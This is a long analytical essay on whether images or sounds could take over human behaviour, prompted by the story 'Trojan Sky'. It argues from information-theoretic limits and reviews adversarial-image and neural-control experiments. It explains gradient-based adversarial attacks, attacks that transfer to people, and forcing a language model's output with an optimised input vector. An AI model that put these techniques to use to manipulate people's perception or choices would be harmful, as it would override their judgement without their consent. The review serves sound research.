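Zheng and Meister use blindfolded Rubik's cube solving to check whether finger movement limits the typist's rate, because solvers study the cube before they start to turn it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹, or 2⁶⁵, possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A recent record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. Carrying out the solution then took about as long, so perception and movement seem to run at similar speeds.

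Other tasks give similar results. When people in laboratory tests press a key to match one of several lights, each extra bit adds a fixed amount of time, and their rate is about 5 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people pointing with a computer mouse.

The individual figures are not precise. For the video game Tetris, Zheng and Meister assume up to 36 possible placements for each piece and three to four pieces a second. That works out to 15 to 21 bits per second, but they report about 7. An error of that size hardly affects their main point, that the senses gather information about a hundred million times faster than people act on it.

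The most substantial objection is that the figure leaves out unconscious processes such as walking. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes could reveal much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). A walker constantly adjusts many muscles to stay upright, and a measure based on deliberate choices misses nearly all of these adjustments.

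Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high rates, estimates that describing a person's posture as they move takes about 465 bits per second. It counts 14 major joint groups, allows each only ten positions and samples them ten times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). But this treats each joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. A half-bent knee will not straighten and then bend fully within two tenths of a second, so the real rate must be lower.

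A later paper, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), explains that Zheng and Meister's number counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. When someone types, pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not, and neither does an unrelated twitch. On this reading, Sauerbrei has little conflict with Zheng and Meister, because they are counting different things.

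Deliberate choices matter more for takeover than the details of movement. A sender who wants someone to campaign for a candidate does not need to specify how that person keeps their balance on the way to a doorstep, because the person's own nervous system works that out from the feel of the pavement and the position of their limbs. Sauerbrei's objection still matters, because if sensory information can guide the muscles without a deliberate choice, ten bits per second cannot be the limit on everything the senses do to the body.

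### The narrowest stage

The figures for successive stages can be combined using a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a message cannot add information about what the sender chose. Let *X* be the stimulus the sender chooses, *Y* the resulting state of some stage in the nervous system, and *Z* what the person does. If *X* affects *Z* only by way of *Y*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

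where *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits that *Y* reveals about *X*.

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what *Y* and *Z* together reveal about *X*. One is to start with what *Y* reveals and add whatever *Z* reveals once *Y* is known. The other starts with *Z* and then adds *Y*. The totals must be equal:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*).

The term *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) is zero because *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, so it adds no information about *X* once *Y* is known. The last term cannot be negative because learning *Y* never reduces information about *X* on average. So *I*(*X*; *Z*) cannot exceed *I*(*X*; *Y*).

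Suppose a sender can show a night watchman any of 1,024 pictures, but the watchman registers only whether a lamp in the picture is red, green, white or unlit. The sender's choice contains ten bits, of which at most two reach him. Even a sender who knew everything about the watchman could bring about at most four different responses. He might do many other things that night, but the choice of picture would not determine which.

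The same reasoning applies to every stage in a chain, so a sender's control over behaviour can't exceed what the narrowest stage can carry. This limit applies to the total information carried over time. At ten bits per second, an hour would allow 36,000 bits, and a person who remembers them can act on them long afterwards.

The theorem covers only influence that passes through the stage in question. If there are two routes from the eye to behaviour, a bottleneck on one does not limit the other. The optic nerve gives a dependable bound for images because everything the retina sends to the brain travels along it. Ten bits per second is not an equally dependable bound on all influence, because nobody has proved that every influence on a person passes through the kind of deliberate choice that Zheng and Meister measured.

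The optic nerve's transmission rate is also a poor estimate of how much control visual media could have over a person. Koch and colleagues note that retinal cells transmit at higher rates in response to visual noise, like the static on an untuned television, than to natural scenes, so if a higher rate meant more control, static would influence people more than films do.

### Why a short message can be enough

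A message sent at a low information rate can still have a large effect, because much of that effect can depend on what the listener already knows. A fire alarm can empty an office block with only one bit because the people inside know what it means.

Ordinary language works similarly, but without a prearranged code. *Self-Improvising Memory* describes it as a low-bandwidth channel. A speaker cannot copy the state of their neurons into a listener's head, so the listener's brain has to turn a few words into physical changes that fit the most sensible interpretation. A poem requires much more interpretation than a recipe.

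When the listener's brain contributes more, the sender has to supply fewer bits but has less control over the result. Two people who read the same poem may come away with opposite ideas of what the poet was urging them to do. The sender has to spell out anything the listener would not think of unprompted.

Stating a goal takes little information. "Get Alice Brown elected mayor" has 29 characters. Even at two bits per character, to allow for a name the listener couldn't have predicted, that is about 58 bits, which would take less than six seconds to convey at ten bits per second. A 100-word paragraph explaining what she stands for would add about 500 bits and take less than a minute. Anyone who took up the goal could campaign for months, using their own knowledge of the town to decide which doors to knock on.

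The senses do carry a lot of information, but takeover would hardly need it. Even the narrowest stage that Zheng and Meister describe could carry a description of almost any goal in a few minutes. This also weakens the objection that the rate is too low for takeover, because a sender could still tell someone what to want. But bandwidth does not explain why anyone would adopt the goal, and most people who heard the sentence about Alice Brown would carry on with what they were doing.

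High bandwidth would matter more to a sender who wanted to control a person's movements in detail, or to steer the brain with images that mean nothing to the viewer, because such a sender could not rely on the person to supply the missing details.

The estimates differ a good deal in how directly anyone has measured them:

| Stage | Rate (bits per second) | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
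| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | Range, noise and speed of one cell, times six million | Assumes that every cone varies independently over its full range |
| Optic nerve, capacity | Up to 100 million | One million fibres at 50 spikes a second and two bits per spike | Assumes strong firing in every fibre |
| Optic nerve, natural scenes | About 9 million | Recordings from guinea-pig retinas, scaled up tenfold | Treats cells as independent and people as large guinea pigs |
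| Input to the primary visual cortex | 10,000 | Figure quoted in a review | Conflicts with the view that little is lost on the way |
| Auditory nerve | About 3 million | 30,000 fibres, with firing assumptions taken from the eye | Not a measurement of the ear |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | Drawings named after a half-second view | Viewers may go on thinking after the drawings vanish |
| Memorising | 5–18 | Competition records | Counts only what people can reproduce |
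| Reading | 19–45 | Eye movements or words per minute, at one bit per character | The two methods disagree |
| Speech | 13–39 | Words per minute, or recordings in 17 languages | The higher figure leaves in much redundancy |
| Deliberate action | About 10 | Typing, puzzles, games and reaction tests | Leaves out most control of movement |
| Body posture | Up to 465 | 14 joint groups with ten positions, sampled ten times a second | Treats joints and successive moments as independent |

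## Whether there are too many possible actions for any input to select

A few seconds of speech can name almost any goal, but the sceptical reader objects that a sender cannot bring about most courses of action, because there are more of them than there are possible inputs. Whether there are more depends on how long the person watches or listens and on what counts as a course of action.

### Counting messages and responses

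Consider one person in one state, with a particular set of memories, a mood and a place to be. A sender chooses a message of *n* bits. There are 2ⁿ such messages and each leads to one response, so the sender can bring about at most 2ⁿ different responses. If the person is capable of 2ᵐ responses, and *m* is larger than *n*, the share of them that the sender can select is at most

2ⁿ / 2ᵐ = 1 / 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ.

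For example, suppose a warehouse manager can signal a packer with eight different rings of a bell (three bits), and the packer has five parcels to load into a van. The parcels can be loaded in 120 different orders, but the rings can select at most eight of them, so at least 112 are out of the manager's reach. The number is higher if several rings lead to the same order.

The number of responses a person can make also limits how many a sender can select. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, prove a version of this for any agent that exchanges signals with its surroundings. An agent's plasticity is the influence of what it observes on what it does. Its empowerment is the influence of what it does on what it later observes. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces the idea of empowerment to a 2005 definition based on channel capacity.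 Someone watching a screen observes whatever the sender does, so the viewer's plasticity and the sender's empowerment are the same quantity.

To measure it, Abel and colleagues extend a quantity called directed information. If *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on are the observations and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the actions that follow them, the basic version is

*I*(*O* → *A*) = Σᵢ *I*(*O*₁…*O*ᵢ ; *A*ᵢ | *A*₁…*A*ᵢ₋₁).

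For each action in turn, the sum adds the bits that the observations so far reveal about that action beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. This separates a salesman's influence on a customer from the customer's influence on the salesman, whereas a simple correlation between their words would mix the two.

Abel and colleagues show that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period cannot add up to more than the number of bits its observations can carry or the number its actions can carry, whichever is smaller. A listener who steers a conversation with questions therefore leaves the speaker with less control than the bandwidth of speech would suggest.

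### A day of action

Speech carries at most about 39 bits per second, so one minute of it carries 39 × 60 = 2,340 bits. A person who makes deliberate choices at ten bits per second over a 16-hour waking day produces 57,600 × 10 = 576,000 bits of action. A minute of speech can therefore select at most one in 2⁵⁷³⁶⁶⁰ of the ways the listener could spend the day. *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, a popular book on mathematics, gives ten bits as about three decimal digits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Written as a decimal, the share would begin with about 172,000 zeros.

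The sceptic is plainly right about this case. The speaker would have to talk for more than four hours at 39 bits per second, or more than twelve at the 13 bits per second of a comfortable narration, before the bound no longer ruled anything out. The listener would also have to remember it all. It would be better to dictate the day's actions through an earpiece as they happened, which the bound allows because speech carries at least as many bits per second as deliberate action.

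Vision gives the opposite result. At ten million bits per second, close to the estimate for the optic nerve, a minute of vision carries 600 million bits. That is more than a thousand times what the day of action requires, so 58 milliseconds would be enough. There are about as many distinguishable minutes of vision as there are ways to spend nearly three years of deliberate action. Counting the body's posture as well as deliberate choices doesn't change the result, since even the high estimate of 465 bits per second gives only about 27 million bits for the day. So the sceptic's claim that the actions outnumber the visual inputs is false for sequences of actions.

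But the bound is only a limit on how much control is conceivable. In Abel and colleagues' terms, an agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity, however rich its observations are.

The comparison also changes if images affect behaviour only through what people recognise in them. Recognition conveys at most 50 bits per second, or 3,000 bits a minute, which is hardly more than speech. Images could then select almost none of the possible day-long sequences of actions. The counting objection to images therefore depends on the sceptic's other objection, that vision influences behaviour only through the judgement "this looks like X". If some images can bypass that judgement, the number of day-long sequences is no obstacle.

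### Rules instead of sequences

A policy describes someone pursuing a goal better than a fixed sequence of actions does, because it specifies what the person would do in each situation that might arise, including the many that never do. For example, a canvasser tries the back door if the gate is locked and asks for a donation if they meet a supporter.

There are far more policies than sequences. Whether to carry an umbrella might depend on three yes-or-no facts: whether it is raining, whether the journey is by car and whether the person has a free hand. These facts make 2³ = 8 possible situations. A policy gives a yes-or-no answer for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 policies. With 30 facts there are 2³⁰ situations, about 1.07 billion, and selecting any one of the possible policies takes one bit per situation.

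A minute of vision carries only 600 million bits, so it could select at most one in every 2⁴⁷⁴ ᵐⁱˡˡⁱᵒⁿ of these policies. The sceptic is right again, although only another 47 seconds of viewing would close the gap. But the gap grows quickly, since every further fact doubles the number of situations.

| Yes-or-no facts that matter | Bits needed to choose a policy freely | Viewing time at ten million bits per second |
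|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1 minute 47 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 30 hours |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 3,650 years |

Everyday situations differ in far more than 60 ways, so no realistic exposure could give a sender a free choice among policies.

Ordinary life could not do so either. At ten bits per second, someone could learn 3 × 10¹⁰ bits in a century, slightly fewer than are needed to specify an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for every combination of 35 true-or-false facts. People still have policies for situations with many more facts, because they ignore most of them and apply a few simple rules to the rest, such as "take the umbrella if it is raining and I am on foot".

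A fairer count would therefore include only policies that a human brain can represent. Abel and colleagues suggest a version of their measure that does this by tracking how much observations influence which policy the agent adopts from a finite class it can hold. Nobody knows how large that class is for people, but it must be a tiny fraction of all theoretically possible policies. No sender could install the rest in a person, who would be unable to follow them.

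### Short descriptions of complex behaviour

The standard measure of how much information it takes to specify something is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of symbols, this is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program, "print 01 half a million times", can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than the list of results.

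Most strings are like the coin tosses, which we can also prove by counting. There are fewer than 2ᵐ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than *m* − *k* bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of *m* bits has a program more than *k* bits shorter than the string. With *k* = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

The counting objection applies the same reasoning to behaviour. Most possible policies have no pattern. Someone following one might carry an umbrella at one bus stop and leave it behind at the next for no reason. No short message could specify such a policy, but there seems to be little reason to specify one. The policies senders care about, such as trying to get a certain candidate elected, have short descriptions because what to do in each case follows from a single aim.

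How short a description can be depends on who receives it. *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* points out that the same string of bits can stand for a number, a line of text, a program or a colour picture. What a person can do with an instruction also depends on what they have already learned. "Play the Moonlight Sonata" takes a couple of seconds to say, and a pianist who knows the piece can respond with a quarter of an hour of music, while someone who has never touched a piano can understand every word and still be unable to comply. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* explains why even a direct connection to the brain would not easily fix this: a copy of one pianist's brain activity would have to match the other person's hands, muscles, hearing and experience. If the sender wanted a thousand notes picked at random from the 88 keys, even the pianist would need to be told every one, which would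 take about 6,500 bits, or almost eleven minutes at ten bits per second.

The fire alarm works like the request for the sonata. If 300 people take three minutes to leave a building, together they make about 540,000 bits of deliberate choices, nearly as much as one person makes in a day. They hold doors, choose staircases and look for colleagues. The alarm supplies only one bit of this, so it is inflexible. It can't make the same 300 people line up in order of age unless someone has told them beforehand that the bell means this.

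### A laboratory version with language models

An experiment on language models separates what a message supplies from what its receiver supplies. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a single input could make a model produce. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Kuratov and colleagues left the model unchanged, put one extra vector in front of the text, and adjusted the numbers in that vector a little at a time until the model reproduced a chosen passage.

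One vector could make Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from old novels with at least 99% accuracy. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. The vector removed a similar amount of uncertainty in both cases, roughly 4,900 bits for the novels and 4,500 for the random words. The passages from novels could be longer because the model could already predict much of their text from patterns in English. Memorisation does not explain the difference, since the limit was the same for fan fiction that appeared after the model's release.

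The same experiment shows that a channel's capacity can overstate how much control it gives. A small model of one billion parameters uses a vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each, which can hold 32,768 bits. In theory, that is enough for about 1,900 tokens of any text. The small Llama model reproduced 512 tokens of a novel and 316 tokens of random words, and its vector removed less than a tenth as much uncertainty as its capacity allowed. Kuratov and colleagues had complete access to the model and could search for as long as they liked, so a lack of knowledge or time doesn't explain the shortfall. A later paper, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), finds that the unchanged model limits how much a vector can convey.

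If brains behave at all similarly, the 600 million bits in a minute of vision greatly overstate what a sender could do with it. The comparison is loose, because the model only had to output a text, not adopt a goal. *Progressive Cramming* also links these vectors to a loss of ability on other tasks, which suggests that an input can force an exact response while impairing the receiver. A sender who needed the receiver to remain capable would have to avoid that.

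### Whether people are as programmable as computers

The sceptic supported the counting objection by saying that humans are, in principle, at least as programmable as a computer. This is true in the sense that a person with a pencil and enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program, though a program of a billion steps would take 32 years at one step a second.

This kind of programmability undermines the objection it was supposed to support. A programmable machine can do anything it can compute if it is given the right program. If people were programmable in the same way, every course of action that a program can describe would have an input that produced it. There would be too few short inputs to cover all these actions, but a sender could produce any of them with a long enough message.

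People aren't programmable in that way, because a processor executes the next instruction it receives, while a person working through a program with a pencil has to agree to continue. To take over someone's behaviour, a stimulus must work even if that person would otherwise have refused, and the number of possible programs doesn't affect whether they refuse.

The sceptic added that an adversarial input could probably not take over much of a person's higher thinking. That may well be right, but it needs evidence about how brains work, and the claim would be just as strong if people had only a hundred possible actions.

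### When one outcome is enough

The defender of the takeover claim replied that the sky in "Trojan Sky" needs to produce only one harmful result. This is a sound answer to the counting objection, because there could be an input that produces a particular response even if most responses have none.

The buttons on a 200-song jukebox, for example, can select only a tiny fraction of the millions of songs in existence, so a song picked at random will almost certainly not be available. But someone who wants to hear a particular song can't infer from this whether the jukebox has it, and has to read the labels to find out.

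The same is true of goals. Selecting any one of a million goals takes about 20 bits, or about half a second of speech. Zheng and Meister use the game of Twenty Questions to suggest that people can think of any one of about a million things within a few seconds. The counting bound therefore allows a sender to have a separate message for every goal on such a list, but it is also consistent with a person hearing all million messages and adopting none of the goals.

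A sender also rarely needs an exact sequence of actions. If the aim is to have someone post a certain letter before five o'clock, any day that includes posting it by then will do. Suppose one in a million possible days meets that condition. Narrowing the possibilities to those days again takes about 20 bits, and the other 575,980 bits of the day can be whatever the person likes. In general, the sender needs log₂(*B*/*T*) bits, where *B* is the number of possible courses of action and *T* is the number that would satisfy the sender, so a less specific aim takes fewer bits.

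In some cases a sender needs no choice of message at all. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, treat control as a reduction in uncertainty about the state of a system. Imagine a lamp in a closed room that may be on or off. A button that switches it to the opposite state is useless to someone who cannot see in, because the lamp is as likely to be on after the press as before. One glance through the keyhole, worth one bit, would put this right. But a button marked "off" leaves the lamp off regardless of how it started, so nobody needs to look. Touchette and Lloyd prove that the same holds in general:

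Δ*H*(with observation) ≤ Δ*H*(without) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

Here Δ*H* is the largest reduction in uncertainty that a controller can achieve, and *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits it has gathered about the system. Each bit of observation can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. The first term on the right can be large even without observation, when a single action drives many starting states to the same end state. Touchette and Lloyd also show that a controller that can't observe the system never does better by varying its action than by always using the best one.

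This seems to conflict with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a well-known principle of control theory. According to *Computational Mechanics*, a paper on pattern and prediction, a controller can reduce the uncertainty in what it controls by at most "the entropy of the control variable". If someone always presses a lamp's "off" button, the choice of button has no entropy, but it still determines whether the lamp is on. This is consistent with the law, which is about how much better an observer could predict the lamp's state by learning which button was pressed, because an observer learns nothing from this if the button is always the same.

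Measures of influence based on bits also miss the effect of an input that could not have been different. Abel and colleagues note that, by their definition, an agent has zero plasticity if its surroundings could not have been otherwise. A broadcaster who could show only one film, and showed it to everybody, would exert zero bits of influence even if the film converted every viewer to a new religion. This also applies to the sky in Ngo's story, which plays the same patterns to anyone who looks up.

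It therefore matters a great deal whether any input has the same effect on a person whatever state they are in, as an "off" button does on a machine. Some inputs can disrupt people this way. A flashing light, for example, can cause a seizure in a susceptible viewer whatever that viewer was thinking about. Nobody has shown that any input can reliably give people a lasting new goal. Controlling people without observing them is harder if small differences between them grow with time. Touchette and Lloyd show that when every available action spreads a system's possible states apart, a controller without observations only disturbs the system. If the uncertainty doubles at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to keep it from growing. Keeping a person on a narrow course for weeks might be like that, and a sender would then have to keep learning about the person.

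In the defender's example, the victims also go on to break others. The sky delivers 600 million bits in a minute, and a victim would need about fifteen days of continuous gesturing to pass them all on, even at 465 bits per second, the high estimate for posture. In the story, a minute or so of gestures can be enough. So either the part of the pattern that does the damage is at most about 28,000 bits long, or the gestures work in some other way, such as by getting other people to look at the sky, which would take very few bits.

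### What counting can rule out

The entries below give the largest choice each sender might want to make and whether a minute of input has enough bits for it. "Possible" means only that the input has enough bits.

| What the sender wants to choose freely | Bits needed | One minute of speech | One minute of vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether or not one fixed result occurs | 1 | Possible | Possible |
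| One goal out of a million | 20 | Possible | Possible |
| Every deliberate choice in a 16-hour day | 576,000 | Impossible for almost all days | Possible, unless recognition is the only route |
| A yes-or-no answer in each of 2³⁰ situations | 1.07 billion | Impossible for almost all policies | Impossible for almost all policies |

This argument most weakens the case for arbitrary control, in which a sender can make any person follow any rule whatsoever, because no realistic exposure could carry enough information for that. A brief spoken message also cannot specify someone's day in detail. Nor can a sender make people use abilities they lack, unless the message is long enough to teach them. After a short message, someone who knows nothing about electricity grids might want to cause a blackout but would not know how.

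Takeover in the strict sense requires much less, because the person's own planning only has to serve a goal the sender chose. The subtler glitchers in "Trojan Sky" are an example. One reader guessed that the attackers had given them the smallest possible addition, an interest in glitchers, and left their human intelligence to work out the rest. Ngo replied that this was almost exactly what he had intended. An interest in glitchers takes a few dozen bits to describe, so the counting objection does not apply. To rule out such an attack, a sceptic would have to show that no image or sound could give a person that interest.

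## Whether images and sentences can steer the brain without persuading

A photograph of a flooded village can persuade someone to give money because it shows that people need help. The patterns of light in "Trojan Sky" change what viewers do without giving them any reason to act. Two kinds of experiment bear on whether real stimuli could work like that. In one, researchers show people images designed to fool machines. In the other, they use a computer model of the brain to design images or sentences that raise or lower the activity of chosen neurons or brain regions.

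### How to fool an artificial network

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers and gives a probability for each label it knows. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Training uses calculus to adjust the network's internal settings until the right labels get high probabilities. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, explains that an attacker can use the same calculus to change the picture instead. The attacker calculates the gradient, a list of slopes showing how much the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats the process.

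In symbols, the attacker has a picture *x* with the correct label *y* and a network *f*, and looks for the change *δ* that makes

*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

as large as possible while keeping the size of *δ* below a limit *ε*. Here *L* measures the network's error. To get a particular wrong label, such as "truck" for a photograph of a bear, the attacker makes the error for "truck" as small as possible instead.

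A rough calculation shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose that changing one of the 150,528 numbers by a single level, on a scale from 0 to 255, moves the network's score for "truck" by only 0.001. If all the changes push the score the same way, they move it by about 150. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.4. Real networks are more complicated, but there too the attack is powerful because the attacker knows the slopes.

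Nobody can calculate these slopes for a brain. Doing so would require a map of the strength of every relevant synapse and an exact account of how each neuron responds, and the brain would have changed by the time the map was ready. An attacker could instead try altering one number in the picture at a time and watching the person's reaction. At a fifth of a second per picture, one round would take more than eight hours, and noise would hide the reactions to such small changes.

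Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, avoided the problem by relying on transfer. An image that fools one network often fools others, even those with a different design or different training images, and an image that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool the next. The researchers treated the human brain as another network that they could not look inside.

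### Altered pictures in front of people

The researchers gave ten neural networks an extra layer that blurs the edges of a picture roughly as the eye does, then designed alterations to fool all ten at once. No pixel value could change by more than 32 levels out of 255, which is enough to notice on a screen but does not normally change what an unhurried viewer would call the picture. The 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by random patterns that cut short further processing, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

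Any alteration to a picture might cause mistakes, so the researchers also showed pictures with only the alteration turned upside down. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse when the alteration was the right way up. So did 23 of the 32 who sorted broccoli from cabbage, and 16 of the 24 who sorted spiders from snakes. In another test, neither answer was right. When shown an aeroplane altered towards "dog", for example, people chose "dog" more often than chance would predict, which a loss of picture quality can't explain.

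The effect on people was modest. In an experiment with the same design and number of people, reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), the alterations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down versions. The attacks of Elsayed and colleagues had fooled two networks that were not used to design them between 57% and 89% of the time. People also do better with more time. When 50 participants could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, they made mistakes on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

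Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why unhurried people do so much better. The visual cortex has many connections from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, and the networks had none. These connections may make people harder to fool, or people may be just as easy to fool, but by attacks that researchers can't find using networks without such connections.

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested much smaller alterations, with no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, such as a photograph of an omelette, and had to say which looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". About 390 people took part in each of three variants of this test. With changes of at most two levels out of 255, people chose the version altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time,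 where guessing would give 50%. For a network that the researchers had not used to design the alterations, the classification matched the intended one 85.3% of the time. Larger changes, of up to 16 levels, had a stronger effect on people. Participants also changed their answers when the question changed from "cat" to "truck", so they were not just picking the clearer picture.

The difference between 52% and 85.3% is larger than it looks. If a sender picks one of two alterations and a viewer gives the matching answer with probability *p*, each choice conveys at most

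1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. For the network this comes to about 0.4 bits. For a person it is about 0.001 bits, so the sender would need almost 900 choices to get a single bit across.

The test also made the effect as easy as possible to find, because nothing in a picture of an omelette suggests which version is more like a cat. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 levels. Google DeepMind (2024), where some of the researchers worked, says in its summary that machines no longer identify the original image but people still see it clearly. Alterations this small seem to sway people's choices when nothing else settles the question.

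### Changing what people report seeing

The largest effects come from networks that are hard to fool. To make a network robust, its trainers repeatedly find the alteration that misleads it most and then train it to give the right label anyway. An attacker then has to make changes that also affect how people see the image. In an example from *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the attack makes a robust network misread a handwritten 9 by erasing part of the loop, which leaves something that people would also read as a 4 or a 7.

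In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks to alter photographs, then showed the results to 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer chose one of nine animals. The researchers limited the total change to a picture rather than the change to each pixel. On their measure, two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the alterations were no larger than 30. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 30 would shift each pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255, ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues tested.

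About 90% of the time, people shown alterations of this size no longer reported the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The same method worked on holiday-style snapshots from the internet (55%) and on random noise (70%). Alterations of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the target animal also did almost nothing. Longer viewing, at least up to 800 milliseconds, did little to weaken the effect.

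Altering the image strongly controls what people say they see, and how this works is fairly clear. The altered dog has frog features that people can recognise, so they call it a frog. A painter could also turn a dog into a frog, but it is surprising how small a change is enough. The viewers were trying to name the animal, so the changed picture gave them a reason to answer differently.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested whether such pictures can exploit differences between people. First, 246 people judged almost 20,000 ambiguous handwritten digits. A model adjusted to one person predicted that person's answers about 5% more accurately than a model of the whole group. The researchers then brought 18 people into the laboratory, adjusted a model to each of them using about 500 answers, and made digits that the two people in a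 pair were meant to read differently, one seeing a 3, for example, and the other a 5. Pairs disagreed about these digits 3 percentage points more often than about the digits from the first round, and the share of disagreements that went in the planned direction rose by about 12%.

The sceptical reader of "Trojan Sky" expected a stimulus that worked on one person to affect another differently. Wei and colleagues' results support this, but they also suggest that some of the difference is predictable and that a sender could use it. The gain was small, and it concerned digits that were already hard to read.

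### Driving chosen neurons

Other researchers have measured neurons directly rather than studying what people see. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's visual pathway. They used an artificial neural network as a model of that pathway and searched for images that the model predicted would excite a chosen recording site. These images excited the sites more than natural images did.

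In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) targeted the inferior temporal cortex, which is further along the pathway and has neurons that respond to whole objects. On the first day, three monkeys with electrodes in their brains looked at more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, the researchers fitted a network to the responses of about ten recording sites and used it to alter a new set of photographs in ways that were hard to see. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs.

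One site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones, although the alterations were nearly invisible to people. Across four experiments, the intended change in activity averaged about two-thirds of a site's normal range. This change was 2.6 times as large as the unintended changes for a single photograph, and 4.9 times as large when the researchers averaged over many photographs. They also made the activity of six sites spell out "MIT" when plotted as a grid.

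Nobody could do this to a stranger in the street, because the method needs electrodes in the viewer's brain and thousands of test pictures. Each alteration also has to suit the picture it is applied to. When the researchers used their model to search for one fixed pattern that would work on any photograph, it predicted no net effect. The eyes jump to a new spot several times a second, so a sender would have to know where the viewer was about to look and calculate a new alteration in time. Ten sites are also very few in an area with about ten million neurons.

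The monkeys received water for keeping their eyes on a dot, a task that required no decisions. The researchers did not test whether the altered pictures changed anything the monkeys perceived or did.

Sentences can also change activity in the human brain predictably. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute and colleagues used a brain scanner to measure how strongly people's language areas responded to 1,000 sentences. They trained a model to predict the response from a GPT language model's representation of each sentence, then used the trained model to pick new sentences that should produce a very strong or very weak response. These sentences had the predicted effects in people whose data had not been used to train the model.

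The response depended a lot on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, so the result is less sinister than "controlling the brain with sentences" might sound. The scanner measured activity in areas that process language, not whether someone agreed with the sentence. A garbled sentence can keep these areas active without changing what the reader believes.

None of these experiments offered people or monkeys a choice between things they cared about, which the devaluation test for goals requires. The gap between each measurement and an action is as follows.

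| Experiment | What the stimulus changed | What nobody measured |
|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Which of two buttons people pressed after a brief glimpse | Any effect beyond naming the picture |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Which of two versions of a picture people thought more cat-like | Whether this works for trust, fear or liking |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | Which animal people reported | Whether they would act on the mistake |
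| Wei and colleagues | Which digit each of two people reported | Anything except ambiguous images |
| Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo | Firing in a monkey's V4 | Perception and behaviour |
| Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues | Firing at about ten sites in a later visual area | Perception and behaviour |
| Tuckute and colleagues | Overall activity in human language areas | Belief and behaviour |

### The 1997 Pokémon broadcast

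Outside the laboratory, a scene with flashing lights in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* made viewers ill when it aired on Japanese television on 16 December 1997. Ambulances took nearly 700 people to hospital, most of them children, and some had convulsions.

The medical explanation is photosensitive epilepsy. In a small minority of people, some kinds of flicker make large groups of neurons in the visual cortex fire together, and this activity can spread and become a seizure. Many people with the condition do not know they have it until something triggers a seizure. But the condition does not account for everyone who felt unwell. Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew later argued that many of the milder cases, which people reported after the news had spread, were mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety produces real symptoms.

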